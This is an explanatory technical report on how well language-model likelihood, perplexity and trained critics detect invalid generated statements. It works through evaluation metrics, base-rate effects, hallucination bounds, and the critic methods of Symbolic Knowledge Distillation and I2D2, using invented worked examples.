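# How well model likelihood and trained critics detect invalid generated statements

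## What does it mean for a filter to detect invalid statements?

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of writing to assign probabilities to text, and it can produce new text by drawing from those probabilities. It can write short statements far faster than people can check them. In *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation*, West, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021) used GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020, to write 6.46 million statements about everyday causes and effects, for instance that someone who starts running gets in shape. Human judges rated a sample of 3,000, accepting 78.5%, rejecting 18.7% and giving no verdict on the rest. Checking the millions of remaining statements by hand was impractical, so the project needed a filter.

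A filter of this kind scores each statement and discards those that score below a cut-off. "Detecting" an invalid statement only means scoring it below the cut-off. The score doesn't show why a statement is invalid, and the filter usually discards some valid statements too.

Two obvious scoring rules are the probability that a language model gives to the text and the score from a critic, a separate classifier that researchers train on human-labeled statements. West and colleagues tried both on their everyday-knowledge statements, but their results are hard to understand without knowing the measures they used.

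### The probability of a sentence

Language models work on tokens, which are pieces of text: often a short word, sometimes part of a longer word or a punctuation mark. Going from left to right, the model assigns a probability to each token given the ones before it. The likelihood of a text is the product of these probabilities. For a text u of N tokens:

P(u) = P(u₁) × P(u₂ | u₁) × … × P(u_N | u₁ … u_N₋₁)

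Products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, so researchers take the logarithm and flip the sign. The result is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is low for text the model finds probable. It comes in a summed version, −log P(u), and a per-token version, which divides the sum by N. Perplexity is the exponential of the per-token version, as Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, write it:

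PPL(u) = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log P(uᵢ | u₁ … uᵢ₋₁) )

A perplexity of 5 means that the model's uncertainty about the next token was, on average, the same as if five tokens were equally likely.

If a model gives the five tokens of "Ice floats on water." (counting the full stop) the probabilities 0.02, 0.1, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5, their product is 0.0004. The negative natural logarithm of the product is 7.82, or 1.56 per token, and the exponential of 1.56 is about 4.8. The table adds a longer true sentence and a short false one. All the probabilities are invented.

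| Statement | Token probabilities | Summed NLL | NLL per token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice floats on water. | 0.02, 0.1, 0.5, 0.8, 0.5 | 7.82 | 1.56 | 4.8 |
| Ice floats on water because it is less dense. | 0.02, 0.1, 0.5, 0.8, 0.1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.8, 0.5 | 12.65 | 1.27 | 3.5 |
| Ice sinks in water. | 0.02, 0.01, 0.5, 0.8, 0.5 | 10.13 | 2.03 | 7.6 |

The false sentence scores better than the longer true one on summed NLL because it has half as many tokens. On NLL per token, both true sentences score better than the false one. Perplexity always ranks sentences in the same order as NLL per token. *Shades of Zero* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) averages over tokens to avoid this effect of length, and West and colleagues compared their critic with both summed and averaged NLL.

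Averaging likelihood over tokens corrects for length but for little else. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* that per-token likelihood also reflects how predictable the text is in general. In their data, most models gave higher likelihood to the short, conventional answers of Meta's Llama 3 models than to the long, backtracking ones of DeepSeek's reasoning models. Rare words also lower likelihood. Hu and colleagues give the example that an air fryer may score worse than an oven as a place to bake a cake just because people write about air fryers less.

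The 0.0004 above is the chance that the model, with no preceding text, would write exactly those five tokens, not the chance that the statement is true. Half of the summed NLL comes from the opening word, "Ice", which has no bearing on whether ice floats. Hu and colleagues avoid this part of the problem by giving several endings the same beginning and scoring only the endings, but that isn't possible with a collection of statements on different subjects.

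### False statements and incoherent ones

In this report, a statement is valid if human judges or a reliable check accept it as true or generally true, and invalid otherwise. This definition groups false statements that describe something a person can imagine, such as "Cows lay eggs," with statements that don't describe anything, such as "A ladder forgives Tuesday."

West and colleagues had three judges rate each statement as always or often true, sometimes or likely true, farfetched or never true, invalid in the narrow sense of making no sense, or too unfamiliar to judge. The first two answers counted as acceptance and the next two as rejection. The researchers trained the critic only on the difference between accepted and not accepted, so a true but obscure statement could be grouped with nonsense. The judges agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 40.8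 out of 100, so some of the "invalid" labels are surely debatable.

People can mostly tell falsehood from nonsense. Hu and colleagues asked 149 participants to sort event descriptions into probable, improbable, impossible and nonsense. The impossible events included baking a cake inside a freezer, and the inconceivable ones included baking it inside a sigh. Participants called the inconceivable events nonsense 83% of the time. They called the impossible events impossible 63% of the time and nonsense 24% of the time. When 50 other people rated the events' likelihood from 0 to 100, the two kinds of event were indistinguishable, with means of 5.0 and 4.2. The five neural language models in the study nonetheless gave the inconceivable endings lower probability, on average, than the impossible ones.

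That doesn't hold everywhere, so a likelihood filter won't always drop nonsense before falsehoods. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) built harder comparisons, and under some conditions every model they tested did worse than chance. The models assigned a higher probability to a brake giving a car a parking ticket than to an explorer giving it one. Apparently, the topical fit between "brake" and "car" can outweigh whether the statement makes sense. The total number of invalid statements a filter removes can therefore tell us little about how many were nonsense and how many were falsehoods.

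Some statements fit neither label well. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) adds a third class, "neither", for cases where what a model has learned supports neither the statement nor its negation. This class is defined relative to the model's knowledge, whereas Haller and colleagues define true and false by the state of the world. Their definition is the one that matters for a filter, since the user wants statements that are true, not merely ones the model has grounds for. *VERA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which describes a critic for everyday knowledge, excludes such statements by admitting only declarative statements that need no further context and have an objective yes-or-no label.

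### Counting what a cut-off keeps

This report treats valid statements as the positive class, so a "true positive" is a valid statement that the filter keeps and a "false positive" is an invalid one that it lets through. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the same convention, marking valid text with a plus and errors with a minus, and it counts misspellings as well as false birthdays as errors. Much of the literature on hallucination (fluent but false output) instead treats false sentences as positive, because the goal is to detect them. Anyone comparing numbers across papers first has to check which class each paper treats as positive.

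Four quantities describe a filter's performance at a single cut-off. Precision is the share of kept statements that are valid. Recall is the share of all valid statements that the filter keeps. The retained share is the fraction of all statements that the filter keeps. The fourth quantity, the share of invalid statements removed, measures detection most directly. It needs to be reported because precision and recall can both be high even when a filter detects nothing. For example, if 95% of the statements are valid, a filter that keeps everything has 95% precision and 100% recall.

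Here are ten invented statements in the order in which an imaginary filter ranks them, best first.

| Rank | Statement | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People carry umbrellas to stay dry. | valid |
| 2 | A thirsty dog wants to drink. | valid |
| 3 | Penguins fly north for the winter. | invalid (false) |
| 4 | Someone who oversleeps may miss the bus. | valid |
| 5 | Knives can cut bread. | valid |
| 6 | Cows lay eggs. | invalid (false) |
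| 7 | Wet paint leaves marks on clothes. | valid |
| 8 | A ladder forgives Tuesday. | invalid (incoherent) |
| 9 | Moths gather around lamps. | valid |
| 10 | Soup divides the smell of seven. | invalid (incoherent) |

Six of the ten are valid, so the base rate, the share of valid statements before any filtering, is 60%. Three possible cut-offs give:

| Statements kept | Retained share | Precision | Recall | Invalid removed |
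|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 2 | 20% | 2/2 = 100% | 2/6 = 33% | 4/4 = 100% |
| Top 5 | 50% | 4/5 = 80% | 4/6 = 67% | 3/4 = 75% |
| Top 9 | 90% | 6/9 = 67% | 6/6 = 100% | 1/4 = 25% |

Recall equals the retained share times precision, divided by the base rate (for the middle row, 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.6 = 0.67). Which of the three rows is best depends on how bad it is to keep a false statement and how bad it is to lose a true one.

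Two other measures cover the whole ranking and need no cut-off. Average precision (AP) is the mean of the precisions at the rank of each valid statement. In the example these precisions are 1, 1, 0.75, 0.8, 0.71 and 0.67, so AP is 0.82. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random valid statement ranks above a random invalid one, so guessing gives 0.5. The six valid and four invalid statements in the example form 24 such pairs, and 17 are in the right order, so AUROC is 0.71.

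AP and AUROC depend only on the order of the scores. Calibration concerns the scores themselves. Among the statements that a calibrated critic scores at 0.8, about 80% are valid. A calibrated critic can still be useless. One that gave each of the ten example statements a score of 0.6 would be perfectly calibrated but could not rank them. A critic can also rank statements well and be poorly calibrated. Liu and colleagues found their critic overconfident and corrected it by dividing its raw output (the number it computes before converting it to a score between 0 and 1) by a constant. With a constant of 2, for example, a score of 0.88 becomes 0.73. Every score moves toward 0.5 but the order doesn't change, so AP and AUROC stay the same.

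### Why the base rate comes first

The same filter can produce very different precision on different piles of statements. Let b be the base rate, TPR the share of valid statements that the filter keeps (the true positive rate, another name for recall) and FPR the share of invalid statements that it keeps (the false positive rate, or one minus the share removed). Out of all statements, the filter keeps a fraction b·TPR that are valid and a fraction (1−b)·FPR that are not. Hence:

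precision = b·TPR / (b·TPR + (1−b)·FPR)

Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, derives this formula with the ratio of positives to negatives in place of b. In Lu and colleagues' version, b is the accuracy of the model that produces the answers. They subtract b from the precision to get "verifier gain", the improvement due to filtering alone.

Suppose a filter keeps 90% of valid statements and 30% of invalid ones.

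| Base rate | Precision | Gain over base rate | Retained share | Invalid removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 92% | 12 points | 78% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 25 points | 60% | 70% |
| 0.2 | 43% | 23 points | 42% | 70% |

Passing the filter multiplies the odds that a statement is valid by TPR/FPR, which is 3 here. Odds of 4 to 1 become 12 to 1, a precision of 92%, and even odds become 3 to 1, a precision of 75%. Both precisions come from the same filter, but a reader who saw only those numbers would conclude that one filter was much better than another. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) makes a similar point with 20 items. Its classifier has a precision of 0.6 with 10 positives and 10 negatives, and 0.33 with 5 positives and 15 negatives, while its accuracy is 0.6 both times.

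Carrying the formula from one set of statements to another requires TPR and FPR to stay the same. They do if only the mix of valid and invalid statements changes. But a better generator may make fewer and subtler errors, and then FPR rises along with b.

AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate, apart from sampling noise. AP does, heavily. A random ranking of a long list has an AP close to the base rate, because a random selection contains valid statements in about the proportion of the whole. On short lists it does slightly better than that. *Average Precision at Cutoff k under Random Rankings* (2025) works with the case in which chance alone places m relevant items among N. For a complete ranking the expected AP is

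(1/N) · [ H + (N − H)·(m−1)/(N−1) ], where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N.

With 6 valid statements out of 10, this comes to 0.69, so the example's 0.82 is less impressive than it looked next to the base rate of 0.60. With 600 out of 1,000, it comes to 0.603, and the difference from the base rate no longer matters.

An AP score therefore can't be interpreted without the base rate. Swapping the positive class also changes the baseline. For sentences from GPT-3's biographies, *SelfCheckGPT* (2023) lists a random score of 72.96 out of 100 for finding the non-factual ones and 27.04 for finding the factual ones. *FactSelfCheck* (Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) used the same biographies and a second dataset with far fewer false sentences, with falsehood as the positive class in both. Average NLL per token scored 79.20 on the biographies, which is 23% of the way from random to perfect. On the second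 dataset it scored 22.85, where random guessing scored 21.70, so it was only about 1.5% of the way. A rival method that checks each sentence against further samples from the model scored 46.91 on the second dataset. That is 32% of the way from random to perfect, a better result by this measure than the 79.20 on the biographies.

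## Why does likelihood say something about truth, and where must it fail?

Pretraining, the first stage of training, adjusts a language model's parameters to give a very large body of text as high a probability as possible. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, points out that no term in this objective refers to the world. The objective rewards a model for matching how often people write things, so a high probability means that a text is typical, and any link between likelihood and truth has to come from the training text.

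Likelihood is linked to truth partly because facts influence what people write. People write that ice floats more often than that it sinks, because it does float. *Commonsense Knowledge Mining from Pretrained Models* (Feldman, Davison and Rush, 2019) relied on this link when it used likelihood as a stand-in for truth. It also helps that a question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones. Suppose half of the texts that date some battle give the right year, and the other half are spread evenly over ten wrong years. A model that copies these frequencies gives the right year a probability of 50% and each wrong year 5%. The right year is then ten times as likely as any single wrong year, even though the model writes a wrong year half of the time.

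### One truth, many errors

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters preferred the correct solution in 87.4% of pairs. Krestnikov then compared the probability of the correct solution with the combined probability of every error that could have appeared in its place. The correct solution received 59.0% of the total, compared with the 50% it would receive if the model simply matched the frequencies in the training data. Most of the apparent preference for truth arose because the probability of a wrong solution was divided among the possible errors.

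Krestnikov treats this splitting as a flaw in the pairwise measure, and it is one when asking whether training favours truth. But it is an advantage for a filter, which scores statements one at a time, so each error is judged only on its own likelihood.

The advantage disappears when the false solutions all contain the same mistake. In the main experiments with a single consistent false rule, the model preferred the correct solution in only 43.5% to 48.8% of pairs, depending on its size. Length explains part of the shortfall, since the false solutions were 0.58 tokens shorter on average. (The model did prefer correct solutions over those following another false rule, which corrupted only the first multiplication, and Krestnikov has no explanation for this.) When false solutions were more common than correct ones, the model usually preferred them. It did so in 72% of pairs when 60% of the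 solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did. The models were small and the problems artificial, but common misconceptions are similar in that many people repeat the same wrong answer.

### What else moves likelihood

Truth is only one influence on how often people write a sentence. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, break the probability of a sentence s into parts:

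P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) · P(g | m) · P(m)

Here m is the message a writer wants to express, and g indicates whether the writer expresses it grammatically. The sum covers all messages and both values of g. The last factor can outweigh the others. For example, a model may assign a higher probability to the ungrammatical "He went to the store herself" than to the grammatical "Cordelia went to the store herself", because people write "he" far more often than "Cordelia".

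The researchers measured how much this matters with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and the much larger Llama 3 70B. In pairs of sentences that differed in little besides grammar, the models gave the grammatical one a higher probability about 80% of the time. When the researchers pooled all the sentences and ranked them by likelihood, the AUROC never exceeded 0.75. A filter for generated statements always works on a pooled list. The experiment tested grammar, but the argument should also apply to truth, since a true message can be rare and a false one popular.

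Likelihood also depends on wording. Feldman and colleagues found that GPT-2 gave "musician can playing musical instrument" a log-likelihood of −5.7 and "a musician can play a musical instrument" −2.9, though both express the same fact. They also note that people rarely state common sense explicitly, because everyone already knows it. The most obviously valid statements may therefore be among the least written, which is a problem when filtering everyday knowledge by likelihood.

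Even when two sentences are nearly identical, words other than the decisive ones contribute to the difference in their likelihoods. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (Prins, Punzo and colleagues, 2026) compared such pairs in four open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. In its two grammar tasks, the decisive words accounted for at most half of the difference in perplexity. In a task on stereotypes, even the full stops contributed. Some of this is unavoidable, since a changed word alters the predictions for every token after it.

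This table shows how a misconception can score higher than a true statement. The probabilities are invented, and each word and full stop counts as one token.

| Statement | Label | Token probabilities | NLL per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bats are blind. | false | 0.001, 0.2, 0.05, 0.5 | 3.05 |
| Bats can see. | true | 0.001, 0.1, 0.02, 0.5 | 3.45 |
| Solenodons are venomous. | true | 0.000001, 0.2, 0.05, 0.5 | 4.78 |

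The misconception that bats are blind has the best score. It beats the statement about solenodons, which are rare venomous mammals, only because people seldom write about solenodons. The other three tokens have the same probabilities in both sentences. The misconception beats "Bats can see" because people often repeat that bats are blind, while hardly anyone writes that they can see.

### Two attempted repairs

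The simplest fix is length normalisation, which averages over tokens. This removes most of the penalty on long sentences, but it doesn't change the ranking of the three statements above because they all have four tokens.

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for the frequency of the words as well. Feldman and colleagues applied it to statements stored as triples, such as (ferret, AtLocation, pet store), with a head h, a relation r and a tail t:

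PMI(t, h | r) = log p(t | h, r) − log p(t | r)

The first term measures how probable the tail is when the model can use the head, and the second how probable it is when the head is hidden. Subtracting one from the other cancels the general frequency of the tail. The probability of the head doesn't enter at all, so a rare subject no longer costs anything. With more invented numbers, the three statements now come out like this:

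| Statement | p(t given h, r) | p(t given r) | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bats are blind. | 0.05 | 0.0005 | 4.61 |
| Bats can see. | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.69 |
| Solenodons are venomous. | 0.05 | 0.0001 | 6.21 |

PMI ranks the rare truth highest, but it still ranks the misconception that bats are blind above the truth that contradicts it. No correction for word frequency can change that, because writers associate bats with blindness.

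Feldman and colleagues first turned each triple into several candidate sentences and used GPT-2 to pick the most probable one. They then estimated the two terms with BERT, a model that predicts hidden words from the words on both sides. They did this both for predicting the tail from the head and for predicting the head from the tail, and averaged the results. They multiplied the first term by a weight λ. With λ = 1 the score is plain PMI, and larger values bring it closer to ordinary conditional likelihood.

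On 2,400 triples, half of them valid, the method reached an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 78.8. The best model trained on labeled triples reached 89.2. Joining the words of each triple without forming a proper sentence lowered the method's score to 68.8, so proper sentences improved the score about as much as supervised training did. The test was probably easy, though, because the invalid triples were made by replacing one element of a valid triple with a random one. This often produces nonsense, while a language model's own errors are usually more plausible.

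The second test used 3,000 candidate triples from Wikipedia. Two people rated each method's top 100 from 0 (makes no sense) to 4 (generally true). PMI averaged 3.00 and the best supervised model 2.61, which Feldman and colleagues take as a sign that their method generalizes better to new data. I put limited weight on this result because they appear to have chosen λ using the same kind of ratings they report, and the two raters agreed only weakly (kappa 0.23).

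Hu, Wilcox and colleagues tried both kinds of repair on grammar. Average log-likelihood and the average PMI between each token and the text before it separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than the other scores, but neither exceeded 0.75.

### A classifier made from the model's own probabilities

Kalai and colleagues prove a connection between the errors a model generates and the errors it would make as a filter. They start with a finite set of plausible strings, each either valid (V) or an error (E), and assume the training text contains only valid ones.

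They then define a test called Is-It-Valid. Half of the test strings come from the distribution of the training text, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random from E. The classifier is the language model with a cut-off: it accepts a string if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Let err_iiv be the share of test strings that this classifier gets wrong, and err the share of errors in the model's own output. Then:

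err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, is the gap between the probability that a string from the model scores above the cut-off and the probability that a string from the training distribution does.

The proof deals separately with the classifier's two kinds of mistake. When the classifier accepts an error, that error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much. The classifier can also reject valid strings. If 30% of the training text scores below the cut-off, which is 15% of the test, then 30% of the model's output, give or take δ, must also score below it. Valid strings below the cut-off can make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's total output, since there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest of the output below the cut-off must be errors.

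Suppose there are 100 equally prominent people and 365 possible birthdays for each, which gives 100 valid claims and 36,400 errors. A model has learned 50 of the birthdays and, for the other people, guesses evenly among the 365 dates. It gives each learned birthday a probability of 1/100 and each guess 1/36,500, just under the cut-off of 1/36,400. The classifier therefore rejects the 50 true birthdays that the model hasn't learned, which make up a quarter of the test. Since δ is zero, the bound implies that the model's error rate is at least 49.7%, and the actual rate is 49.9%.

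The bound is weaker when the correction terms are large. A yes-or-no question has one valid answer and one error, so |V|/|E| is 1 and the bound is uninformative. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate bound for multiple choice. They also argue that pretraining keeps δ small. If a model put too much or too little probability above the cut-off, rescaling those probabilities would lower the training loss, and training should find such a simple improvement. Post-training has other objectives and can make δ larger. Real training text also contains errors, which Kalai and colleagues expect to raise the error rate further.

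Turned around, the bound looks like good news for likelihood:

err_iiv ≤ (err + |V|/|E| + δ) / 2

If 10% of a model's outputs are errors and the correction terms are negligible, the classifier misclassifies at most 5% of the test statements. But half of those statements are random errors, most of which the model would almost never write. A filter for generated statements has to catch the errors the model did write, and the model assigned those a reasonable probability.

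The classifier can do far better on the Is-It-Valid test than on the model's own output. For example, a model might write 10,000 different statements with equal probability, of which 9,000 are valid and 1,000 are false, out of a million possible errors. The training text contains the same 9,000 valid statements, also with equal probability. The classifier accepts all of the valid statements and one in a thousand of the possible errors, so it gets only 0.05% of the Is-It-Valid test wrong. On the model's own output, it accepts everything, including the 10% that is false. No other cut-off would help, since all the statements the model writes have the same likelihood.

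In the birthday example, by contrast, the cut-off removes every wrong guess, along with the few lucky ones. The theorem allows both outcomes. Likelihood works well if a model spreads probability over many guesses, and badly if it concentrates probability on a few plausible errors, as with a popular misconception. Likelihood also depends on how often people write about a subject. If they write about one actor a thousand times as often as about one botanist, a wrong birthday for the actor can easily score higher than the right one for the botanist.

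Likelihood has a further problem with long samples. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (2024) proves that when a model generates a long text, the text's log-perplexity is very likely to be close to the average entropy of the model's predictions at each step. The score then mostly reflects how uncertain those predictions were, or how many ways the text could have continued. The log-perplexity of a short statement can vary more around that average.

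A filter that keeps only the most likely statements may select for dull ones. Aboulalaâ gives the example of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. All heads is the most probable single sequence, yet long series of tosses almost never produce it. In open-ended writing, the most probable text is often repetitive or bland.

### Facts that appear only once

An earlier result concerns how many errors to expect in the text a filter checks. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) considers arbitrary facts, such as what somebody had for lunch, which no rule can predict. Its argument uses the Good–Turing estimate of how often something new will turn up. Suppose a training text mentions birthdays ten times: Ann's five times, Ben's three times, and Cem's and Dora's once each. Two of the ten mentions are of birthdays that appear only once, so the estimate is that 20%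 of future mentions will be of a birthday not yet seen.

A calibrated model has to match this, so about 20% of its birthday claims will be ones that it hasn't seen. It has no way to tell which of the unseen claims are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones. Nearly all of that 20% will therefore be false. With a probability of at least 99% over training sets of n examples, the bound is:

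hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 · (facts / possible hallucinations) − 7/√n

This version assumes that all unseen claims are, on average, equally likely to be true. *Innovation* (2026) states more generally that the model has no reliable signal for telling facts from falsehoods outside its training text. The bound doesn't cover arithmetic, where a model can learn the rule, or facts that the training text repeats. For instance, Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to invent book titles, since most real titles appear many times.

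Kalai and colleagues later derived a similar bound from Is-It-Valid that also covers prompts and "I don't know" answers. One of its correction terms is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples. This term is 12 percentage points for a million examples and half a point for a billion, so the bound is weak for small training sets.

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) found in simulations that the hallucination rate rose roughly in line with the share of facts seen only once in training. Making the model less calibrated could also reduce the rate. Giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples halved it in some cases.

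For a filter, the bound mainly concerns the base rate, but it also implies a limit on detection. If the training text doesn't establish which unseen claims are true, the model's probabilities can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones. A cut-off may remove all of these claims, true and false alike. The same limit applies to a critic unless its own training covers the relevant facts.

### Calibrated on tokens, calibrated on claims

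Kalai and Vempala's result depends on what "calibrated" means. They give the example of trigram models, older language models that predict each word from the two before it. These models produce mostly gibberish even though they are naturally calibrated on tokens, meaning that when one gives a word a probability of 10%, that word follows about 10% of the time.

Kalai and Vempala therefore define calibration in terms of claims. Pieces of information that a model generates with a probability of about z should each make up, on average, a fraction z of natural text. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) explains that this definition applies to meaning, so paraphrases count as the same statement.

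A likelihood filter scores one wording of a claim. Suppose a model gives two claims a probability of 1% each, but people always express one of them in the same words and the other in 50 equally common ways. The fixed phrase then has a likelihood of 1%, and each of the 50 paraphrases has a likelihood of 0.02%. Fixed wording raises the likelihood of slogans and proverbs in the same way, whether or not they are true.

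Even calibration on claims differs from a critic's calibration, because it compares the model with what people write rather than with what is valid. A model that made every claim as often as people do would be perfectly calibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense, but it would still repeat common false claims, such as that bats are blind.

### A wrong answer with perplexity near zero

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model can copy a string of zeros and ones incorrectly even when its log-perplexity (the average NLL per token) on the correct copy is close to zero. The proof assumes that the model is a transformer with a common kind of position encoding and that it always chooses the most probable next token.

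The proof builds on an earlier continuity theorem. If two inputs have the same length and the same last symbol, and differ in a small enough fraction of positions, the model's predictions for them are almost identical. Flipping one bit in a long string changes a tiny fraction of the positions, only 0.1% in a string of 1,000 bits. So if the model copies the original string correctly and with high confidence, its predictions hardly change after the flip, and it writes out the original string, getting the flipped bit wrong.

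The correct copy of the changed string contains one very improbable bit, but log-perplexity is an average over all the bits, so that bit has less effect in a longer string. Suppose the model gives it a probability of one in a million and every other bit 0.999. The log-perplexity is then 1.38 for a string of 10 bits, 0.14 for 100 bits and 0.015 for 1,000. If the model were completely certain of every other bit, the log-perplexity would approach zero as the string got longer.

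Veličković and colleagues checked this with a small transformer they trained on copying and with Google's open model Gemma 3 4B. They compared a string of 0s with the same string ending in a 1. As the strings grew longer, the probability of copying the final 1 correctly fell sharply, while the log-perplexities of the two strings converged. The Gemma results showed the same trend but were noisy, partly because the model sometimes ended its answer too early.

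The averaging problem affects filters mainly on long texts. One wrong year barely changes the average NLL of a 300-word biography, but in a ten-token statement it counts for a tenth of the average. Summing the NLL instead would avoid diluting the error, but would again penalize longer texts.

The same proof has a more troubling consequence for filters. The model gives the correct answer near-zero perplexity but writes the original string instead, and it gives every bit of that string a high probability. A filter that scores this output would find no improbable token, whether it sums or averages the token scores.

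### Confidence and accuracy

The second part of the paper concerns confidence. Suppose a model answers two-way questions and always gives its chosen answer the same probability, 1 − γ. If it is right with frequency a, its log-perplexity on the correct answers is:

L = −a · log(1 − γ) − (1 − a) · log γ

A model with 90% accuracy and a confidence of 0.99 has a log-perplexity of 0.009 + 0.461 = 0.47. One with 85% accuracy and a confidence of 0.85 has a log-perplexity of 0.138 + 0.285 = 0.42, so choosing the model with the lower perplexity means choosing the less accurate one. Most of the more confident model's log-perplexity comes from its mistakes, because it gives the correct answer a probability of only 0.01 each time it is wrong. It would need an accuracy of about 91% to match the other model's log-perplexity.

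Veličković and colleagues plot curves along which perplexity stays constant while confidence and accuracy change. For a model that is right half of the time, many increases in confidence require accuracy to rise by 5 to 10 percentage points to keep perplexity constant. If a model is accurate but hesitant, perplexity can improve even as accuracy falls. For example, L drops from 0.55 at 90% accuracy and a confidence of 0.6 to 0.50 at 80% accuracy and a confidence of 0.8.

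To see how often this happens in practice, they trained a transformer to tell whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones, and saved a copy every 100 steps. On strings of up to 16 bits, the lengths used in training, copies with lower perplexity tended to perform better (a correlation of −0.94). On 128-bit strings, copies with higher perplexity tended to perform better, and the most accurate copy had one of the worst perplexities.

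These results are about choosing between models using questions with known answers. A filter instead scores whatever a single model wrote, without an answer key. The results still matter for filtering because a filter needs the model's confidence to vary with its correctness, and in the worked example it doesn't. One model gives every answer it chooses a probability of 0.99, and the other gives 0.85, whether the answer is right or wrong. Ranking either model's answers by likelihood would therefore give an AUROC of 0.5.

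## How is a critic trained on human labels, and how far does it carry over?

Unlike a likelihood filter, a critic is trained on a sample of the generated statements that people have labeled for validity. It has to generalize to the rest of the collection, and perhaps to statements from other models or on other subjects.

### From labels to a filter

The first step is to generate the statements. In West and colleagues' collection, each statement is a triple of an event, a relation and an inference, such as "X takes up new employment because X wants to be self sufficient". The largest GPT-3 model generated 165,000 events. A smaller, cheaper version then generated ten inferences per event for each of seven relations, including what X needed beforehand, what X wants afterwards and what could prevent the event. Removing duplicates and fragments left 6.46 million triples.

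In the second step, the researchers drew 10,000 triples at random and had one crowdworker judge each. Random sampling gives the critic the same mix of errors that it will later have to filter. At $0.17 per task, the crowdworkers' pay came to at most $1,700, compared with an estimated $6,000 for generating the collection. The researchers used 8,000 triples for training, 1,000 for tuning and 1,000 for the final test.

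The third step is to train the classifier. West and colleagues started from RoBERTa-Large, a 2019 language model with 355 million parameters that turns a text into a list of numbers. They first trained it on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labeled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Then they added a small network that converts the list of numbers into a score, and adjusted all the parameters of both to fit the labels on the triples. Training on MNLI first gave the best precision and recall of the options they tried, probably because a triple is also a pair of texts that may or may not fit together.

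The last step is to choose a cut-off. West and colleagues describe the filtered output as a product of the generator and the critic:

P(x) ∝ P_G(x) × A(x)

Here P_G(x) is the generator's probability of writing statement x, and A(x) is 1 if the critic accepts x and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a generator writes three statements with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the critic rejects the second. Dividing by the retained share, 0.7, gives the other two probabilities of 0.5/0.7 = 0.71 and 0.2/0.7 = 0.29. In practice, deleting the rejected statements from a large sample has the same effect, so the calculation is unnecessary. The formula also shows that a critic can't add a true statement that the generator never writes or change the proportions among accepted statements.

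In *I2D2*, Bhagavatula, Hwang and colleagues (2022) applied the same steps to general statements such as "birds can fly", generated with GPT-2 XL, a much weaker model with 1.5 billion parameters. They labeled about 12,000 statements, up to four for each of roughly 3,000 concepts, and also trained a RoBERTa-Large classifier as the critic. They kept these concepts separate from the rest, so the critic couldn't succeed just by learning which concepts tend to produce bad statements. A random split of triples doesn't guarantee such separation. But the GPT-3 collection has 6.46 million triples, and only 8,000 were used for training, so about 5% of the test triples should share an event with a training triple. Memorized events therefore can't explain much of that critic's performance.

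I2D2 also repeats the procedure. The generator trains on the statements that the critic accepts, then writes a new batch. Before filtering, 45% of the statements in the first batch were valid, compared with 58% in the second and 62% in the third. I2D2 also retrains the critic on labeled samples from each new batch. This seems wise, because the generator also learns from the invalid statements that the previous critic accepted.

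A critic may need far fewer than 8,000 labels. West and colleagues trained separate critics for two other language models and for a collection written by people, using 1,400 labels for each critic, and all three raised precision. This experiment did not test whether one critic works for several sources.

### Awkward phrases and mismatched pairs

A critic could score well without checking whether the inference follows from the event, because some triples contain an event or an inference that is odd by itself. West and colleagues' example is a person who "has a fire in the bath". Other triples join two reasonable halves that contradict each other, such as someone who can't find his shirt and as a result is wearing it. To separate detecting odd phrases from checking whether the two halves fit together, the researchers tested critics given only part of each triple. The last column shows each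 critic's improvement over a random ranking as a share of the improvement a perfect ranking would achieve.

| Information available to the critic | AP | Progress from random to perfect |
|---|---|---|
| None (random order) | 79.3 | 0% |
| Inference only | 81.9 | 13% |
| Event only | 86.2 | 33% |
| Event and inference, without interaction | 87.1 | 38% |
| Full triple | 94.0 | 71% |

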